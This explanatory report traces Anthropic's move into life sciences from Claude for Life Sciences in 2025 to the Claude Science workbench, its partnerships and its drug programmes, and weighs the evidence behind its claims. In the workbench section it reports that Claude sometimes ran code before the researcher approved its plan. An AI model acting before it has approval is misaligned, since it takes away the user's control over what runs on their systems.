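# Anthropic's move into science: from Claude for Life Sciences (October 2025) to Claude Science and its own drug programmes (2026)

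## Anthropic, Claude and how a drug reaches patients

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2021, that makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions and write text and software. In October 2025 it began selling Claude to life scientists, with links to the programs and databases they already used. A year later it had a research application called Claude Science, a biology laboratory, two biotech companies it had bought, and drug programmes of its own. Observers disagree about why an AI company went this far into medicine and how much its software can shorten drug development.

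Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally committed to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Its shares have traded publicly since November 2026. In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences*, Anthropic says its life science team aims to speed up progress from early discovery to usable treatments "by an order of magnitude", or tenfold.

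### Models, agents and connectors

Anthropic's product page *Claude Science beta* lists five classes of Claude model, which differ in ability: Mythos, Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Fable and Mythos are more capable than Opus. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic restricts who may use it. This matters in biology because some of the same knowledge can be used to make both medicines and weapons. A number after the name marks the version, as in Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Versions change quickly. When the life sciences work began, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as its most capable model, so results from late 2025 and late 2026 come from very different systems.

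An agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little direction between steps. In an example from MedCity News (2026), a researcher tells Claude Science to screen for a promising drug compound, and it carries out the analysis, runs the computing jobs and returns the results. An ordinary chatbot would only explain how to do the screen. Agents can also work together. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that can start other agents and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations.

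To do any of this, Claude needs access to other software, which connectors provide. A connector is a link that lets Claude query or act in another program or database. Connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links.

A biologist whose company keeps its experimental records in Benchling, a program for managing laboratory research, can ask Claude in plain English which of last year's experiments tested a particular antibody and how tightly it bound. Claude turns the question into a query and sends it to Benchling through the connector. It then writes a short summary of the matching records, with links to the original experiments and notebooks so that the biologist can check them. According to Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences*, existing access permissions still apply, so the biologist can't use Claude to read a notebook they aren't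 allowed to open in Benchling. The connector to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, works in much the same way, but the answers come from published abstracts and articles.

Connectors supply Claude with data. An Agent Skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that Claude loads to carry out a particular task the way a laboratory wants it done. The first one Anthropic built for scientists covers single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity one cell at a time. The raw data include damaged cells and bad readings, and specialists have worked out good practice for filtering them. Claude follows that practice each time the skill is loaded, whereas it might otherwise choose different cut-offs on different days.

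### From target to pharmacy

Most drugs work by attaching to a molecule in the body, called the target, and changing what it does. The target is usually a protein. An October 2025 review, *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, describes the usual order of work. Researchers start from genetic or biochemical evidence that ties a molecule to a disease. They then have to confirm that the molecule takes part in the disease and that altering its activity would help. Once they have confirmed this, they test large collections of molecules in the laboratory, or screen them on a computer, to find hits, meaning any that attach to the target.

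A hit is seldom usable as a drug, because it may bind too weakly, also attach to the wrong proteins, or dissolve badly. Chemists improve it by repeatedly designing, making and testing variants. Designers of protein drugs do a similar search for a binder. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes computer-designed binders as small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target to activate it, block it or deliver something to it. According to *DrugGym*, a paper on simulating drug discovery, half of discovery programmes never produce a candidate for preclinical development, and getting that far can take more than four and a half years and $13.5 million on average.

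Preclinical work tests the candidate in test tubes, cells and animals, mainly to learn what dose to give and what harm the drug might do. In the United States, the developer must then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people. The application contains animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans. Reviewers have 30 days to answer, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research. They can order a halt, though they rarely do.

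Human trials come in three phases. In Phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and see the immediate side effects. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it. Researchers learn more about safety and get a first idea of whether the drug works, but the FDA warns that these studies are too small to show a benefit. Phase 3 trials are designed to show a benefit and have 300 to 3,000 participants. Before asking to sell the drug, a developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials.

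*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimates how long each stage takes and what share of candidates survive it. The last column below shows how many of 100 starting candidates would remain, calculated by multiplying those survival rates together.

| Stage | Average length (months) | Average people per trial | Share that moves on | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
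| Non-clinical work | 31.2 | none | 68% | 68 |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 60.2% | 41 |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 35.9% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 65.5% | 10 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | none | 88.3% | 8.5 |

The stages would take a little over twelve years if each began only after the previous one ended, but they overlap. Developers start Phase 2 an average of 16.6 months after starting Phase 1, well before Phase 1 is over. With similar overlap in the later phases, the total is just under ten years. *Trained Immunity*, a guide to developing drugs that act on the immune system, gives a longer estimate of 10 to 15 years. The difference may come from the time before human trials, since Sertkaya and Berger allow less than three years for all of it, while the *DrugGym* figure for discovery alone is about 50% longer. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, put the time from finished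 candidate to approval at about twelve years and the success rate at 8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

Phase 2 stops a larger share of candidates than any other stage in the table. It is also the first serious test, in patients, of whether the researchers chose the right target. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, used a database of 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 28% got through Phase 2. Chancellor put the success rate from Phase 1 to approval at 6.7%, against about 12.5% on Sertkaya and Berger's numbers. Part of the gap may arise because Chancellor treats each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that fails against three diseases counts as three failures. The estimates differ most for Phase 3. Chancellor's pass rate is 55% and Sertkaya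 and Berger's is 65.5%, while the FDA's is 25 to 30%, which is lower than its figure of 33% for Phase 2.

Earlier editions of the same analysis put the rate higher, at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Chancellor sees the decline as partly good news, because companies now look for signs of benefit as early as Phase 1 and drop weak drugs before the expensive trials. But the Phase 3 success rate has also fallen, and failures at that stage cost the most.

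Failure also raises the early stages' share of the cost of a new drug. Sertkaya and Berger calculated that non-clinical work makes up only 7% of what a developer pays out for one new drug. Once they added the cost of failed candidates, and the return the money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, the share rose to 40% of a total of about $879 million. With 8.5% odds of approval, roughly eleven candidates fail for each one that succeeds, and the money spent first is tied up longest. Software that helped researchers choose better candidates could therefore save a good deal of money even if every trial took as long as before.

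Drug development times across the industry grew in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Trials ran longer, partly because of enrolment, and the gaps between them widened. Industry-wide success rates held steady.

### Before October 2025

Scientists were using Claude well before Anthropic had a product for them. Anthropic wrote that they typically used it for single tasks, such as writing code for a statistical analysis or summarizing a paper. Drug companies also used it in other parts of the business, including sales.

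Anthropic's first organised effort in science was a grant scheme, the AI for Science programme, launched on 5 May 2025. It gave researchers, particularly in biology, free credits for using Claude, but the credits did not cover laboratory work. The announcement tied the scheme to "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Applicants had to belong to a research institution, and Anthropic chose among them by their scientific record, the project's likely impact and how much AI could speed it up. The sums were small, up to $20,000 in credits over six months, according to *Anthropic AI for Science Funding Program*, a notice from Auburn University to its researchers.

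In mid-2025 Anthropic hired Eric Kauderer-Abrams as head of biology and life sciences. R&D World reported that Kauderer-Abrams had been running a diagnostics company whose technology detects DNA and RNA. The Org's *Eric Kauderer-Abrams* lists the new hire as co-founder and chief executive of that company, Detect, with a Stanford doctorate in electrical engineering. According to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026), the team Kauderer-Abrams was to lead "barely existed" at the time. Jonah Cool, a cell biologist and geneticist by training, took charge of partnerships.

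Within months the team had its first product, which OODA Loop called Anthropic's first formal entry into the sector. It added connections to laboratory software but contained no new model. Kauderer-Abrams defended that choice in an interview for Tech Brew's *Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*, saying that even a very good tool for designing drugs leaves "90 steps" between the design and the market.

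### Main steps, October 2025 to November 2026

- 20 October 2025: Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports.
- 2 February 2026: Anthropic announces partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, in interviews with Fortune (2026).
- April 2026: Anthropic buys the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*.
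- 30 June 2026: Anthropic releases a test version of Claude Science; at an event for the new tool it announces preclinical drug programmes of its own, The Decoder reports.
- 20 July 2026: Anthropic invites applications for rare disease grants of up to $50,000 in credits.
- Second half of 2026: Anthropic opens 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions to scientists.
- 18 August 2026: Anthropic publishes binders that Claude designed, with successes against 14 of 15 targets, in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*.
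- 16 September 2026: The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is to use Claude Science, reports Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*.
- 17 September 2026: Anthropic releases faster versions of more than 30 open-source biology models.
- 18 September 2026: Anthropic has a biology laboratory, reports Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*.
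- 23 September 2026: Anthropic publishes the laboratory's first results in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).
- 27 October 2026: Anthropic describes work with six partners and its own programmes for rare muscular dystrophies in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).
- 27 October 2026: News emerges that Anthropic has bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotech company, according to 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*.
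- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading, the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

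## Connectors, partnerships and an acquisition: October 2025 to May 2026

Claude for Life Sciences, which Anthropic launched on 20 October 2025, consisted mostly of links between Claude and programs that biologists already used. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the head of the life sciences team, wanted biologists around the world to do a "meaningful percentage" of their work with Claude, as programmers already did, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025).

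The product had six new connectors. Besides Benchling and PubMed, Claude could now reach BioRender, a library of scientific drawings and templates; Scholar Gateway, through which the publisher Wiley supplies peer-reviewed articles; Synapse.org, where research groups share data; and 10x Genomics, whose technology measures gene activity in single cells. The 10x Genomics connector let researchers request analyses in plain English. Claude already had connectors to Google and Microsoft office programs, and it could work with Databricks and Snowflake, two services for storing and querying very large data sets. Anthropic also enlisted consulting firms, including Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG, to help life science organisations use Claude.

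Benchling (2025) explained at the launch that when a scientist asked Claude about Benchling records, Benchling's own AI agents searched the test results and notebooks, and Claude wrote an answer from what they found. Only customers who had switched on Benchling's AI features could use the connector. Benchling's audit logs still applied, so a company could check who had looked at which data.

### How the first skill filters cells

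The first scientific skill checks the quality of single-cell RNA data. A sequencing run produces a table with one row for each cell and one column for each gene, and each entry counts the RNA molecules from that gene in that cell. Some rows come from dying cells or from droplets that held hardly any RNA. If these rows aren't removed, a researcher may mistake a cluster of damaged cells for a new cell type.

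Anthropic's *Single-Cell RNA-seq Quality Control*, the instruction file that Claude loads, sets out four steps:

1. A script calculates several figures for every cell: how many RNA molecules it contained, how many different genes they came from, and what share came from mitochondrial, ribosomal and haemoglobin genes. A high mitochondrial share often marks a damaged cell, because the rest of its RNA has leaked out.
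2. The script removes cells whose figures lie too far from those of the other cells.
3. It removes genes that appear in very few cells.
4. It draws plots of the data before and after filtering, with the cut-offs marked on them.

The second step needs a definition of "too far". For each measurement, the script finds the median *m* across all cells. It then takes each cell's distance from *m* and finds the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation, or MAD. A cell with the value *x* fails if

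|*x* − *m*| > *k* × MAD

where *k* is a threshold that the user can change. Medians suit this job because a few extreme cells hardly move them, whereas they could shift an average a good deal.

With *k* set to 3, if the median cell in a blood sample has 4% mitochondrial RNA and the MAD is 1 percentage point, the script drops cells above 7%. Heart muscle cells naturally contain more mitochondria. If the median in a heart sample is 12% and the MAD is 2 points, the limit rises to 18%. A fixed limit of 7% would remove most of the healthy heart cells.

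Anthropic set the default thresholds loosely to avoid removing rare cell types, and the file includes an instruction for users to check the plots before trusting the result. For mixed tissue, Claude can apply separate limits to different cell types. In one example in the file, the limit for mitochondrial RNA is 15% for neurons and 8% for other cells. The script saves both the filtered data and a version with all the original cells and their quality figures, so a researcher can undo the filtering.

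An ordinary Python script does the calculations and gives the same results every time. Claude recognises when a request calls for the script, runs it, changes the settings if the user asks, and explains the output. The skill covers only the start of an analysis. Researchers still have to correct for stray RNA, find droplets that held two cells, and group the remaining cells into types. Anthropic wrote in *How to use the single-cell-rna-qc skill with Claude* that the skill was for bioinformaticians and other specialists who wanted standard plots without writing the code.

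### The dosing demonstration

At the launch, Anthropic showed a scientist using Claude to compare two preclinical studies of different ways to dose a new drug. When she asked for the data, Claude fetched it from Benchling, then wrote a summary and tables of the main differences, with links to the original records. She reviewed the results and updated the information in Benchling. Finally, Claude wrote a study report of the kind a company could include in an application to regulators.

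Anthropic said this work usually takes days, mostly because someone has to compile the results by hand and validate them, and that Claude had cut it to minutes. The demonstration is weak evidence for that because it was prerecorded, according to Newsio's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025), so viewers couldn't tell how many attempts it took or how Claude would handle incomplete records. Both time estimates were also Anthropic's own. If validation takes up much of those days, the time saved depends on how much validation a careful scientist would still do.

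Even a real saving of several days would be small compared with the 31 months that Sertkaya and Berger allow for non-clinical work, unless a team writes many such reports. SiliconANGLE reported that Kauderer-Abrams told CNBC AI couldn't speed up the whole process and couldn't shorten clinical trials, for example. He expected the gains to come in repetitive analysis and regulatory paperwork.

### Protocol QA and BixBench

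Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the product, scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and 0.79 for a human baseline. It said the model had improved by a similar amount on a second test, BixBench, but gave no score.

Protocol QA tests whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong. The question writers add a mistake, such as a wrong incubation temperature, to a written laboratory procedure, then describe the bad result and ask what would fix it. The original version is multiple choice. BixBench gives an agent short data analysis tasks from bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data.

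The main text of the announcement omits who the human experts were, how many questions they answered and whether they could look things up. Without those details, a four-point lead over them is hard to interpret. The scores are also for the model alone. Anthropic published no test of the product it was launching, Claude with connectors and a skill, so it gave buyers no measure of how often Claude retrieved the wrong record from Benchling.

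Protocol QA is part of a larger set of tests called LAB-Bench. Anthropic has also used a subset of LAB-Bench to evaluate biological risk, according to the contents list of its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. A model that can help a drug researcher fix a failed experiment could also help someone making a weapon.

These scores are now out of date. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 models had come close to the maximum on parts of LAB-Bench or had passed the human scores. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Edison Scientific, wrote a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks. Its protocol questions use longer procedures, some of them unpublished, and the model has to name the error without a list of options. In the categories the two versions share, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one.

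In the new test, models also had to find exact entries in specialised biological databases, which is close to what a connector does. This remained one of the hardest categories even when models could search the web and run code. Laurent and colleagues concluded that reliable access to such databases was a key missing ability. That helps explain why Anthropic began with connectors, although the study didn't test Anthropic's connectors.

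BixBench has changed even more. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, 67 gigabytes on average, and asked them to redo the analysis from beginning to end. The agents had to produce 138 tables and other results, each of which passed if it was close enough to the published one to keep the same biological meaning. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.48, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.46. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.41, partly because it saved some results in the wrong format.

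A score near one half understates the progress since 2025. Each study is a sequence of several analyses, each about as hard as a whole task in the original BixBench, which had challenged models a year earlier. Stronger models have also come out since Koch and colleagues released their results in August 2026. But the agents averaged only 0.10 on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data. They also received detailed instructions about which methods to use, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would choose the right analysis without help.

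Other new tests are based on scientists' work. *K-Bench* (2026) uses requests that users sent to a scientific agent. Benchling, Anthropic's launch partner, has built a test from changes that scientists made to published laboratory procedures. These tasks are closer to daily research than those in Protocol QA, but they have no clear answer key, so the scores are harder to interpret.

### Hospitals, trials and regulators: January 2026

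On 11 January 2026 Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare and extended its life sciences product to clinical trials. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, the company timed the news for the start of the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco, a few days after OpenAI launched a rival health product.

The healthcare side was for hospitals, insurers and the companies that supply them. Anthropic offered it in a form that met HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of patient records. One of its main uses was prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Claude looks up the coverage rules in the insurer's own policies or in the database of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It compares them with the patient's records and proposes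 a decision, with supporting documents, for the insurer's staff to review. Anthropic said prior authorisation reviews can take hours because the information is spread across so many places. Other connectors gave Claude access to the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures and the national register of healthcare providers.

Individual American subscribers on the paid Pro and Max plans could also link their medical records and laboratory results to Claude and ask what a result meant or what to raise with a doctor. Claude fetched only the types of record that seemed relevant to the question, such as medications or recent tests. Users could withdraw access at any time, and Anthropic said it would not train models on the data.

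Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare, "These are not new models or even new products," and described the launch as "a coherent set of connectors". *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency*, the article that quotes him, also cites the company in listing models trained specifically for healthcare among the features. His account fits Anthropic's announcement better, because Anthropic attributed the improvement in Claude's medical abilities to Opus 4.5, its latest general model.

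The October release had concentrated on the work life scientists do before human trials. The January connectors also supported the earlier step of choosing a target and the later step of running trials.

| Connector | What Claude can get from it |
|---|---|
| Medidata | Past enrolment in trials and the performance of trial sites |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | The US register of clinical trials, for planning recruitment, sites and trial design |
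| ToolUniverse | More than 600 scientific tools for testing and comparing hypotheses |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Research papers that have usually not yet gone through peer review |
| Open Targets | Evidence about which molecules might be good drug targets |
| ChEMBL | Data on drugs and other biologically active compounds |
| Owkin | An AI agent that detects cells and maps tumours in images of tissue |

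Anthropic also added several skills. One converts the output of laboratory instruments to Allotrope, a common data format, and another helps scientists choose which research problem to work on. A sample skill drafts clinical trial protocols, which set out who may take part, what they receive and how the researchers will measure the result. It recommends endpoints, the outcomes that decide whether the drug worked, and takes account of FDA guidance and competing drugs.

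Kahn wrote that in a video for reporters, Claude drafted the protocol for a Phase 2 trial of an imaginary Parkinson's drug in about an hour, work that normally takes many days. Phase 2 lasts 34 months on average, so a faster draft barely shortens the process. A better draft might matter more if it kept a company from choosing the wrong patients or endpoint, but the video couldn't show that.

The Medidata connector may have had more potential. Slow enrolment is one reason trials have grown longer, and Medidata has records of which sites recruited well. If Claude helped a company choose better sites, or notice early that one was falling behind, it could save more time than it does by writing documents. Patients would still have to take the drug for as long as before, as Kauderer-Abrams pointed out in October.

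### Two research institutes: February 2026

Anthropic had so far mainly connected Claude to finished products. On 2 February 2026 it announced that it would develop agents with two large American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI).

The Allen Institute, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2003, is best known for maps showing where genes are active in the mouse brain. HHMI is the country's largest private biomedical research organisation. Its work with Anthropic centred on the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, whose scientists developed calcium indicators, molecules that let researchers watch neurons fire. In an interview for *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026), Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's partnerships, said he picked the two because biologists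 everywhere use their data and tools, so faster work there would help other laboratories too.

At the Allen Institute, several specialised agents were to work together. Anthropic (2026) gave them four jobs: combining different kinds of molecular data, managing a database of how biological facts relate to one another, modelling how things change over time, and designing experiments. The Allen Institute published its own list eight days later, and it was noticeably different. There the agents would:

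- describe and catalogue data about the brain, which takes people months
- look for patterns across petabytes of mixed data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes)
- design custom DNA
- sort brain cells into types by their function, shape and other properties.

Only the analysis of mixed data clearly appears on both lists. Perhaps the partners were still deciding what to build. The institute's list is more practical, and much of it is cataloguing and sorting that scientists find tedious. Grace Huynh, who leads AI use there, told Goldman that the institute wanted agents for particular bottlenecks, not for everything. Many of its computational biologists were already using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

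Cool also hoped that agents would help scientists choose between hypotheses. A laboratory might want to run 100 experiments but have money for only ten, and Claude could help rank them. This would be worth more than faster cataloguing, just as choosing better drug candidates is worth more than testing them faster. The ranking would also be harder to check, because nobody would learn what the other 90 experiments would have found.

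The agents at Janelia were for use inside laboratories, where they would draw on a store of experimental knowledge and connect to the instruments and the software that processes the measurements. The project became part of AI@HHMI, a programme on which HHMI plans to spend $500 million over ten years. Anthropic did not state the value of its own contribution to either partnership. It said it expected the Allen Institute partnership to provide detailed feedback from daily research and a chance to see failures that controlled tests don't reveal.

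Anthropic wrote that the Allen Institute project would explore how agents could turn months of analysis into hours, but neither partner had results to report yet.

Within seven months, the work at Janelia led to the Model Hardware Standard, an early version of which Anthropic released in August 2026. It does for laboratory machines roughly what MCP does for software. Each device comes with a description of what it can do, which settings an agent may change and which safety limits apply. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Arco Bast, a scientist at Janelia, used the standard to have Claude steer a microscope across a sample of neurons. Bast said that connecting instruments for a complicated experiment used to take weeks of programming.

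A test at the drug company Genentech went less smoothly. Claude was running a protein measurement with a robotic arm and a machine that dispenses liquids. Bubbles in the liquid caused errors, which Claude mistook for software faults. Its first response made more foam, and people had to step in. The standard works only with equipment that a computer can already control. Buntz noted that Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

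### A start-up and a new director: April 2026

Early in April 2026, several news outlets reported that Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio, a little-known New York start-up. The Information's report of the deal, in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, relied on one person with knowledge of it and put the price at roughly $400 million. A day later, Newcomer (2026) published *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal*, having obtained a letter to investors from Dimension, the venture capital firm that owned half of Coefficient. According to the letter, Anthropic paid just over $400 million, all in shares.

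Coefficient was about eight months old. It had fewer than ten employees according to The Information, and six according to the database PitchBook, which Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* cites. If it had six, Anthropic paid around $67 million per employee. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* pointed out that Coefficient had no disclosed revenue and no publicly known product. The sum was small for Anthropic, which investors had valued at $380 billion in February. *Anthropic buoys biotech ambitions with 400 million acquisition* calculated that the deal cost Anthropic's shareholders about 0.1% of the company.

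Anthropic mainly acquired people. Nathan Frey, Coefficient's chief technology officer, had led a group at Prescient Design, a unit of Genentech that uses machine learning to design proteins and other biological molecules, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal*. Samuel Stanton, another founder, had also worked there. (Fierce Biotech says Frey came from Biogen, but this looks like a mistake, since TechInformed cites Frey's own website for the Genentech job.) The chief executive, Aris Theologis, and a fourth founder, Joyce Hong, came from the business side of biotech.

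Newcomer wrote that Coefficient was developing AI models for biological research and aimed at "artificial superintelligence for science". The Information described a platform on which AI would plan drug research, manage a company's dealings with regulators and look for new drug opportunities. The two descriptions are compatible, and the second is close to what Anthropic's own product was starting to do. Neither report includes evidence of how well Coefficient's technology worked.

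Anthropic confirmed none of this when the news came out. It declined to comment to Newcomer and had not replied to Fierce Biotech by publication. The best evidence for the price is Dimension's letter to its investors, since a venture firm has good reason to give them the right figure. People close to the deal told TechCrunch that it had closed but wouldn't discuss the amount. BioSpace found that Stanton's LinkedIn profile already listed a full-time job on Anthropic's technical staff. The purchase was therefore well supported from the start, but there was less evidence for what Coefficient's software was meant to do.

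The start-up's staff joined Kauderer-Abrams's group. The deal was Anthropic's third acquisition in six months, after two software companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026).

Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, according to *Anthropic Trust Adds Novartis CEO to Board*. Tarre (2026) reported the appointment the next day in *Anthropic appoints Novartis Chief Executive Officer to board*.

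Narasimhan was appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and are meant to ensure that the company balances profit against its public purpose. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave the trust's appointees a majority of the seven directors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He joined a month after the US health department told its employees to stop using Claude, during a dispute between Anthropic and President Trump. The FDA, which is part of that department, had built a tool for its drug reviewers on Claude the previous summer, according to Fierce Biotech.

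Narasimhan kept his job at Novartis, a drug developer and potential customer for Anthropic's software. That made him a useful guide to what drug companies need. His position became more awkward in June, when Anthropic announced its own drug programmes.

In October 2025, most of the biological know-how in Anthropic's product came from other organisations. Benchling's agents searched the notebooks, and the rules for filtering cells came from scverse, a community that develops open-source software for biology. In January 2026, Owkin's agent read the tissue images. R&D World called the Coefficient purchase an escalation because Anthropic had previously adapted a general model and was now taking on a team that had been building biological models from scratch. The team was tiny, and Claude still depended on the connectors for its data. But Anthropic now employed people who had designed biological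 molecules for a drug company and could judge for themselves how well Claude did that work.

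## Claude Science: how the workbench works

Connectors brought data to Claude, but a biologist who wanted a full analysis still had to move between databases, programming tools and a computing cluster. Claude Science, which Anthropic released in beta on 30 June 2026, puts these in one application, which the company calls a workbench. A researcher describes an analysis in plain language, and Claude finds the data, writes and runs the code, and saves the results with a record of how it produced them.

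Claude Science uses existing Claude models, including Opus 4.8 (Quartz, 2026), and Anthropic wrote that the new part was "everything around them". The program runs on the researcher's own computer or on a laboratory server, while the models run on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic's *Get started* points out that the program is easy to mistake for a website because it often opens in a browser tab.

### From a question to a first result

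Suppose a laboratory has single-cell RNA data from the lungs of 20 people, ten of whom have pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. A biologist wants to know which cell types have a more active gene for TGF-beta 1, a signalling protein involved in scarring, in the diseased lungs, and whether any existing compound acts on the protein. The study is invented, but the steps below follow Anthropic's description.

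The biologist types the question into a session, which is one conversation with its own working folder. A coordinating agent starts work on the question. It needs access to the folder that holds the data, so a card appears that lets the biologist allow or refuse access.

The agent may then propose a plan to remove damaged cells, group the rest by type, compare the gene's activity in the two sets of patients, and search for compounds. According to Anthropic's *Core concepts*, the biologist can approve the plan or discuss changes with Claude, but can't edit the text directly. Claude sometimes started running code before getting approval. Anthropic (2026) corrected this in an update on 7 August.

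Because the search for compounds doesn't depend on the cell data, the agent can split the work into tracks that run at the same time. The biologist can read a transcript of each track but can't stop one track without stopping the whole session. A laboratory can also set up specialists, which are agents with a fixed set of skills, connectors and instructions for one kind of work.

The compound search shows why researchers find this work tedious. The gene catalogue Ensembl lists the TGF-beta 1 gene as ENSG00000105329, the protein catalogue UniProt lists the protein as P01137, and the compound database ChEMBL has its own numbering. Someone has to match these identifiers before combining the results, and each database also has its own query language. Claude Science has connectors to more than 60 scientific databases, and its agents do the matching and querying. According to Anthropic's *Connectors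 and skills*, the built-in connectors only read data, and nearly all of them work without an account.

On 22 September, almost three months after the launch, Anthropic repaired its connector for BioMart, a service that translates between gene names. It also removed several tools that failed every time Claude called them, including the ones that look up records in ENCODE, a catalogue of the parts of the genome that control genes. Retrieving exact information from specialised databases was also one of the hardest tasks for models in LABBench2, so a biologist has good reason to check a few of the entries Claude retrieves.

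Meanwhile, Claude writes Python code to analyse the cells. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the files the code can read or change and the websites it can reach. The standard Python setup lacks the packages for single-cell work, so Claude asks permission to create an environment, a named set of packages that later sessions can reuse. Claude filters the cells by the same community standards as the October 2025 skill, then groups them and labels the cell types.

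The data stay in the computer's memory between steps, so Claude doesn't have to load a large file again for each new chart. However, Anthropic's *Tools and environments* states that the memory clears after about 30 minutes without activity, or when Claude has to restart the environment to install a package.

### Sending work to a cluster or rented processors

Samples from 20 people differ partly because technicians handled them on different days. One way to correct for this is to train a small neural network on all the cells. This could take a long time on a laptop, so Claude drafts a job for a more powerful machine and asks before sending it.

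If the laboratory has a cluster (a group of shared computers), the card shows the exact command and script. After the biologist approves, according to Anthropic's *Remote compute clusters*, the application copies the script and data to the cluster and submits the job to Slurm, a program that manages the queue. When the job finishes, the application brings back the results, except for files over about 100 megabytes, which stay on the cluster. Jobs stop after 30 minutes by default, so the biologist has to tell Claude in advance if the training will take longer.

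A laboratory without a cluster can rent processors through its own account with Modal, a cloud computing company. For Modal jobs, the card lists the type of machine and the longest time Modal could charge for. Modal bills by the second, and Anthropic's *Compute providers* warns that there is no spending limit. By default, ten jobs can run at once for up to 12 hours each, and closing the application doesn't cancel them. A researcher who approved ten jobs and forgot about them could pay for 120 hours of machine time.

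Jobs on a cluster also run outside the sandbox with all the biologist's permissions, so a faulty script could overwrite any file that the biologist could. Charles University's *Claude Science on Chimera* describes a version for the university's cluster that has no sandbox, and advises users to treat it "as an agent acting as you".

On 21 October Anthropic reduced the number of approvals by turning on auto mode by default wherever it is available. This setting lets Claude run code and call connectors without asking at every step. Companies decide whether their staff may use it. Anthropic's *Claude Science*, an overview of the application, lists new folders, new websites and remote jobs as requiring the researcher's approval. Researchers who have to approve every line of code may well stop reading the approval cards, but with auto mode on they see less of the analysis as it happens.

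### Trust and the reviewer agent

Anthropic designed the application partly around scientists' distrust of AI. *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) cites interviews in which 79% of the scientists named trust and reliability as their "number-one barrier" to using AI, although 91% wanted it to play a bigger part in their work.

The figures match those from a study Anthropic (2025) published in December 2025 to introduce Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses an AI model to conduct interviews. Anthropic used it to interview 1,250 people about their work with AI. Only 125 of them were scientists, according to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*, so 79% is about 99 people. Even if Anthropic had picked the scientists at random, the margin of error would be around seven percentage points.

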